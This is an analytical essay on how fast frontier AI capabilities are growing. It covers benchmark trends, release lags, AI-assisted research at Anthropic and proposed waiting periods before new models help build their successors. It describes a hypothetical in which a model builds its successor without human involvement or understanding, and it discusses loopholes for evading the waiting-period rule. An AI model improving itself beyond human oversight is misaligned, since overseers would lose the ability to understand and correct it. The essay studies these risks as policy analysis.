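The best ECI score has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, also from Epoch AI, found strong evidence of a speedup in three of the four measures it examined. Two separate straight lines, one before the speedup and one after, best fit the data for those three measures.

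Shorter latency can explain only a small part of the acceleration. To raise growth from 8 points a year to 15 by itself, latency would have had to fall by 0.875 years every year, or almost two years between April 2024 and June 2026. But GPT-4's entire development probably took little more than a year. The release lag may have fallen by around five months since GPT-4, which would add three to six points. Over the 26 months from April 2024, the faster growth added about 15 points more than the earlier rate would have.

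Two pairs of models suggest that short learning cycles helped. In data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 and R1, which DeepSeek made from it and released 25 days later, scored 139.7. The best models normally take more than five months to improve that much. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and scored 11.4 points higher, a gain of about 6 points a year. It also scored about 5 points lower than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

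Record scores rose about 2.5 times as fast with reasoning models as with non-reasoning models, because new records came 1.5 times as often and added 1.7 times as many points. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model beat the previous non-reasoning record about every 80 days, by an average of 1.3 points. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a reasoning model set a new record about every 53 days, by an average of 2.2 points.

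These records come from several competing companies, so they don't count as generations in the learning-cycle formula. But more frequent improvements evidently caused only part of the faster growth. Reinforcement learning also made improvements larger, which would have raised growth even if every project had taken as long as before.

### Did larger projects slow progress?

Epoch AI found that the best score rose linearly, by 14 points a year, from September 2024 to June 2026. The longest training runs probably got longer during this period. If the longest run grew from five months to seven in a year and nothing else changed, latency would rise by two months and growth would fall from 15 points a year to 12.5.

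No slowdown like that is obvious in the data, but developers may have made up the time elsewhere, for example by releasing models sooner after training. Larger runs may also have produced larger gains. The steady trend is therefore evidence against a severe slowdown from larger projects, but not against a modest one. To test for a modest slowdown, we would need each model's development time, which the companies haven't published.

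The trend may also have ended. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, lists a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. If the earlier trend had continued, the best score would have been about 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 164 to 174. One model at the edge of that range could be an outlier or the start of faster growth.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that capabilities are growing faster. METR had access to scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models improved on the company's own version of the ECI by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterward. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's 95 percent confidence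 interval for the new rate as 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier one. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the recent speedup to AI assistance.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the conclusion properly.

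Counting unreleased models can change conclusions about how fast capabilities are growing, because releases show a company's progress late. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could plausibly show steady progress with one jump, at Mythos, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. If a company's internal progress doubles in speed while its release lag stays at six months, the public will see the change six months later. By then, the gap between its internal and public models will have grown from about 7 points to about 15.

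Including internal models could also exaggerate the speedup slightly, because they have no release lag. A three-month lag corresponds to about 4 points at the old rate, so treating released and unreleased models alike could add that much to the apparent gain. But a year at the faster rate added about 14 points, which is too much for this effect to explain.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. This could mean that it learns from each model within weeks, or that it had several overlapping projects and finished them close together. If the projects overlapped, a delay to one model needn't slow the others.

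### Could the index detect a six-week delay?

At 15 points a year, six weeks of progress adds 1.7 points. Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks, so its score could be roughly that much lower at any date after the model was due, unless it makes up some of the time. At the 29 points a year that METR's data imply for Anthropic, the loss would be 3.3 points.

Neither figure is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI's prediction interval for a new record in June 2026 is 8 points wide. A model otherwise exactly on trend would have to come out about 11 weeks late to fall below that interval.

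Scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and test results. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in Epoch's analysis of open models, which covers the period to late May, but 152.6 in its September data. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7 over the same interval. Each change is larger than the expected effect of a six-week delay, and the gap between the two models more than doubled.

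Even a perfectly measured index might not show the delay, because a competitor may set the next record anyway. To measure the delay's effect, we would have to know when the model would have come out without it and how good the model would have been.

A gradual change in the overall trend is also hard to detect. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, tested for a single point at which progress speeds up, but acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous and need other methods. A slowly lengthening latency would pose the same problem, because it would slow progress gradually.

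A more basic objection is that equal gains in ECI points may not be equal gains in capability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the assumptions behind the scale, so straight-line growth on the ECI may be speeding up or slowing down by another measure. This also makes the 1.7 points hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the six-week figure.

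### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months from January to late May 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. An earlier analysis found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The lag would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. That better matches the 8-point gap, which is a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year.

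The lag is longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. Another comparison, based on 17 benchmarks, measured how long open models took to match a score after a closed model first reached it. It found that open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

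Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which would make the lag measured by ECI too short. But the private tests could exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

Open models have stayed months behind closed ones while improving at nearly the same rate, much as the formula for a constant lag predicts. But open developers can learn from models that closed companies have already finished, so this doesn't show that long development doesn't slow progress at the frontier.

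### Why imitation can be faster

OpenAI needed at least ten months to get from its early research to a preview of o1. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after that preview. R1 scored higher than the preview on the ECI, but 3 points lower than the full version of o1. DeepSeek may have started its research before it saw o1, so R1 may have taken longer than four months. But the preview at least showed that this kind of reinforcement learning was worth pursuing.

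An imitator can skip many failed experiments simply because it knows that something works. If the leader has published its method, the imitator can skip still more, as Arcee did when it chose its training algorithm. The imitator may also be able to train on answers from the leader's model, which takes less exploration than finding another source of good examples.

Waiting also reduces the computation needed to reach the same result. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an imitator that starts four months later needs about 31 percent less. Better software and chips whose faults are already known could save more time, but those savings are harder to estimate.

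Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that the company is concerned about competitors copying its methods. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive, so the redactions protect Anthropic's business as well as slowing other developers. Either reason makes sense only if competitors could use the information.

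### What does a leader lose by waiting?

If competitors don't need anything from the leader, a six-week delay brings them six weeks closer, which is about a third of a four-month lead but only about a sixth of an eight-month one. So how much a delay seems to matter depends heavily on whether the lead is measured with public or private benchmarks.

A later release hurts the leader less if competitors are waiting to copy its model, because it delays them too, but the leader still loses six weeks of sales.

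The effect also depends on which step the leader postpones. If it finishes a model on time and delays only the release, its staff can keep using the model and its technical lead may not shrink. If it postpones pretraining, it also has to wait longer to use the model to help build the next one. Competitors that do their own research can catch up in the meantime, but those that mostly copy the leader may run out of new work to copy.

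A leading company can't judge how much time it has from the published lags, because they compare released models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because leading companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public for four months. If an open model matched Mythos four months after Mythos's general release, it would look four months behind, but Anthropic would have had a model that good for at least eight months.

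## Can AI systems doing the engineering shorten the process?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and have probably helped the company improve its models about twice as fast as before. But much of a project consists of waiting for chips, experiments and tests, so Anthropic can't necessarily build each model in half the time.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much those waits limit the benefit of faster engineering:

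overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original schedule that speeds up, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a project takes twelve months, half of which is engineering.

| Speed of engineering | Months of engineering | Other months | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1.33 times |
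| Ten times as fast | 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.82 times |
| Instant | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 times |

Making engineering ten times faster saves 5.4 months. Making it instant saves only another 18 days or so.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another. If they overlap, faster engineering may save even less time. In the invented 18-month schedule, the chips arrive in month 10. If AI systems did the small experiments, data preparation, tasks and scoring, and preparation for users ten times faster, the model would still come out in month 18, because none of those steps is on the critical path. If the chips were there from the start, the same speedup would move the release from month 17 to about month 9.

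### What resists faster engineering?

Chips and data centres are the hardest part to speed up with software, because a better programmer can't make a chip factory deliver sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts longer waits as clusters grow.

Long training runs are also hard to shorten, but less so. Reflection used only 18 percent of its chips' peak speed when it pretrained Beam. If AI systems had doubled that, the productive part of the run would have taken half as long on the same chips. The "other months" in the table can therefore shrink, so six months is a limit only if AI helps with the engineering alone.

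Experiments take time even when an AI system writes the code for them in minutes, and some can't start until others have finished.

People also have to review the work. If engineers spend a tenth of their time reading colleagues' code and the volume grows eightfold, reading all of it at the same speed would take four-fifths of their time. They can leave more of the reading to AI systems, but then they rely on those systems to catch each other's mistakes.

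Outside testing takes up a larger share of a shorter project. Twenty working days of testing make up about 8 percent of a twelve-month schedule and 14 percent of a 6.6-month one. A company in a hurry would then have more to gain from cutting the tests short.

### What have developers measured?

The best-known figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. According to a summary by Fudan University, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories as of May, up from less than 10 percent before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

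Eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much progress, because Claude may write longer programs than a person would for the same purpose, and staff may ask for tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

In September Anthropic published a measure closer to research. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027, but six months of ratings by AI models are a weak basis for predicting a date.

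OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks by OpenAI's agents in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. An agent that finishes most of a task overnight and then waits until morning for help may save a lot of labour without saving much time. OpenAI hopes to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

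Work without a clear right answer is harder to delegate to AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two NeurIPS projects (NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, but they show that an agent can run a project without reaching a conclusion that experts accept.

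### How much faster is Anthropic?

Anthropic's staff give the highest estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

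Earlier surveys had similar problems. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research wanted to know exactly what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent answering. In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and framing of another Anthropic survey, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

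Estimates based on models' test scores are lower. Anthropic's system card for Mythos put the overall speed-up in the company's research well below a doubling. In September, Anthropic still hadn't found a sustained doubling, and its card for Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's November report gave 1.9. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 partly reflects better data, because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

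Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Most of the help came from AI systems assisting researchers. In a reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show Anthropic already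 has. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

METR also separately reviewed Anthropic's August disclosures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public report understated how much progress was accelerating.

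The 1.9 figure may be too high. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. Fist, Khan and colleagues were similarly cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in August. They saw empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but less clarity about how this would affect the pace of capabilities progress.

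None of these figures measures development latency, the time from plan to release. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast because the company finishes each one sooner, because each one is a bigger improvement, or both. There is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that it has shortened development latency.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

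Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computation in training. Suppose algorithms contribute a to each year's growth and training computation contributes c. To double the total without any change in c, algorithms have to contribute

2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

which is 2 + c/a times as much as before. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast. If they provided two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. This matches Cotra's own range of 2.5 to 3.

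Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and can partly replace each other, so that

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so she suggests that the labour multiple today may be around 10. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, which are too weak to confirm it.

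This formula gives similar results to Amdahl's law for small speed-ups but different results for large ones. The table assumes that labour and experiments each account for half of the work, and that only labour becomes faster.

| Speed of labour | Amdahl's law | Cotra's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.33 times | 1.41 times |
| Ten times as fast | 1.82 times | 3.2 times |
| A hundred times as fast | 1.98 times | 10 times |

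Under Amdahl's law, researchers have to run a fixed set of experiments however clever they are. Under Cotra's formula, they can make up for scarce experiments with more thought, for instance by designing cheaper tests or spotting a bug before it ruins a run. Amdahl's law is probably the better guide to a single project whose experiments are already planned. Cotra's formula becomes more plausible over several years, because researchers can more easily change which experiments they need. But nobody has tested it at a hundred times the normal speed of research, and some facts about large models may only be discoverable by training one.

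Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula to question how much of the credit belongs to AI:

progress in software ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If AI quadruples labour and nothing else changes, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research computing power, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli points out that a company has a strong reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive. He calculates that, after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

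His argument is compatible with METR's finding that training computation wasn't the cause, because it concerns the chips used for experiments. But his estimate depends partly on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and outsiders can't see the company's actual figures. It is also debatable how to divide the credit if the company bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful.

Some forecasting models give AI labour an even smaller role. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on computing power for experiments. Under this assumption, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete also grows half as fast. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out runaway acceleration driven by software alone.

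METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed data. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

### Does each generation have to start from scratch?

If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, progress could keep accelerating. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. One argument against a very rapid version is that developers normally pretrain each new base model from scratch. If pretraining takes three months and each generation has to wait for the one before it, even a company that did everything else instantly could complete only four generations a year. Progress could still be fast at that rate.

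Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined this argument in *Will the need to retrain AI models from scratch block a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He concluded that retraining would probably slow such an acceleration but not prevent it, mainly because developers can use better algorithms to shorten their training runs.

A developer can progress faster by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. Suppose each generation makes training four times as efficient. If the developer puts the whole gain into a more capable model, every run lasts 90 days. If it instead uses a factor of 1.25 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 3.2 to improve the model, five runs last 90, 72, 58, 46 and 37 days, or about 302 in total. In those 302 days, the developer would finish five models with the shorter runs and improve them by a combined factor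 of about 336 (3.2⁵). With 90-day runs, it would finish only three models and improve them by a factor of 64 (4³).

The example is optimistic because it assumes that researchers find another fourfold improvement every time, even with less time to look. The runs also cannot keep getting shorter forever, because training steps have to happen in order, attempts in reinforcement learning can take tens of minutes each, and the developer still has to test every model. Retraining therefore sets a minimum length for the cycle, though that minimum may be well below three months.

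A developer could also continue training the model it already has. One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter suggested that this could greatly reduce lead time, and noted that it happens in early 2027 in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress. Continued training works best when the improvement is in the data or the training method. The old parameters may not fit a new architecture, in which case the developer has to start again. Continued training also doesn't remove the wait for a larger data centre.

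Developers can also improve a model through post-training alone, as DeepSeek did with R1. A company could make several such improvements while pretraining its next base model, and use each improved model to help with research. But reinforcement learning runs have also become long, and nobody knows how far post-training can improve one base model.

Given these replies, retraining is a weak argument against acceleration in general, but a better one against the most extreme scenarios, in which AI systems go through many generations within days.

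### Waiting on purpose

Technical limits may not keep the cycle slow, so Amodei wants developers to slow it deliberately. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. His November essay describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used its models to filter data and make calculations on its chips more efficient, which he considers unremarkable. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and that model would build the next. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

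He proposes a waiting period to separate the two. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. It won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on upcoming models until 14 days after it finishes training, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Staff can still use older models for that research, and the rule as reported doesn't stop them from testing the new one. Amodei may increase the number of days over time. He thinks even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

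The effect of waiting for access to a new model depends on what the developer does in the meantime. Suppose a company normally takes 120 days from one model to the next. In the worst case, it can do nothing useful until it has access to the new model, and every day of waiting adds a day to the cycle.

If staff continue with the previous model, they lose only the difference in speed between the two. When the new model would make the work s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days costs

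w × (1 − 1/s)

days. The last two columns of the table show this for a model that makes research 1.25 times as fast as its predecessor and for one that makes it twice as fast.

| Waiting period | Cycle if fully sequential | Models per year | Days lost if the new model is 1.25 times as fast | Days lost if it is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 2.7 | 3 | 7 |
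| 60 days | 180 days | 2.0 | 12 | 30 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 1.7 | 18 | 45 |

In the sequential case, a 14-day delay lengthens the cycle by about 12 percent, a 60-day delay by half, and a 90-day delay by three-quarters. When work overlaps, a 14-day delay makes little difference unless the new model is a very large improvement. It adds nothing if the company would have spent two weeks testing the model before using it anyway.

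When models appear in quick succession, longer waits also mean that researchers use older ones. Anthropic completed Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Under a 90-day rule, its researchers couldn't have used Model 2 for research on future models until October, when Model 4 might already have been finished. They would always have been working with a model one or two generations old. If the projects overlapped, new models might still have arrived as often as before, but their immediate predecessors would have contributed less to building them.

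### Is 14 days too short?

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what waiting periods would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. He modelled how long different measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
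|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a model of how AI progress will accelerate. Lifland assumes that companies keep the rule throughout that acceleration and that it covers every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. For the longer wait, he also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027. Using the same method, he estimates that Anthropic's postponed pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

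Lifland welcomes waiting periods but considers even 90 days too short. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China. He thinks the 14-day rule is useful partly because a company that has organised its research around a short wait could more easily adopt a longer one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more generally to the thinking behind Anthropic's approach. He writes that Amodei has to believe that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

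Enforcement may be a bigger weakness than the number of days. Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier, and Amodei's broader proposal covers only those with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could make many small improvements to a model and argue that none was significant. The company would also have to say when training had finished, which is less clear now that developers keep adding reinforcement learning. If the 14 days begin at an early checkpoint, they may end before the model is complete.

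Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when its researchers start using it. Embedded evaluators could check the usage records, and Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to let them in. Without such a law, the 14-day rule applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it if a competitor gets too close.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Tadepalli's analysis also supports such a limit, because if extra chips caused much of the acceleration, holding back the newest model would leave that cause in place. The limit would slow experiments no matter which model proposed them, and regulators wouldn't have to decide whether one model was significantly better than another. They would still have to tell research apart from ordinary training and customer service, which run on the same machines.
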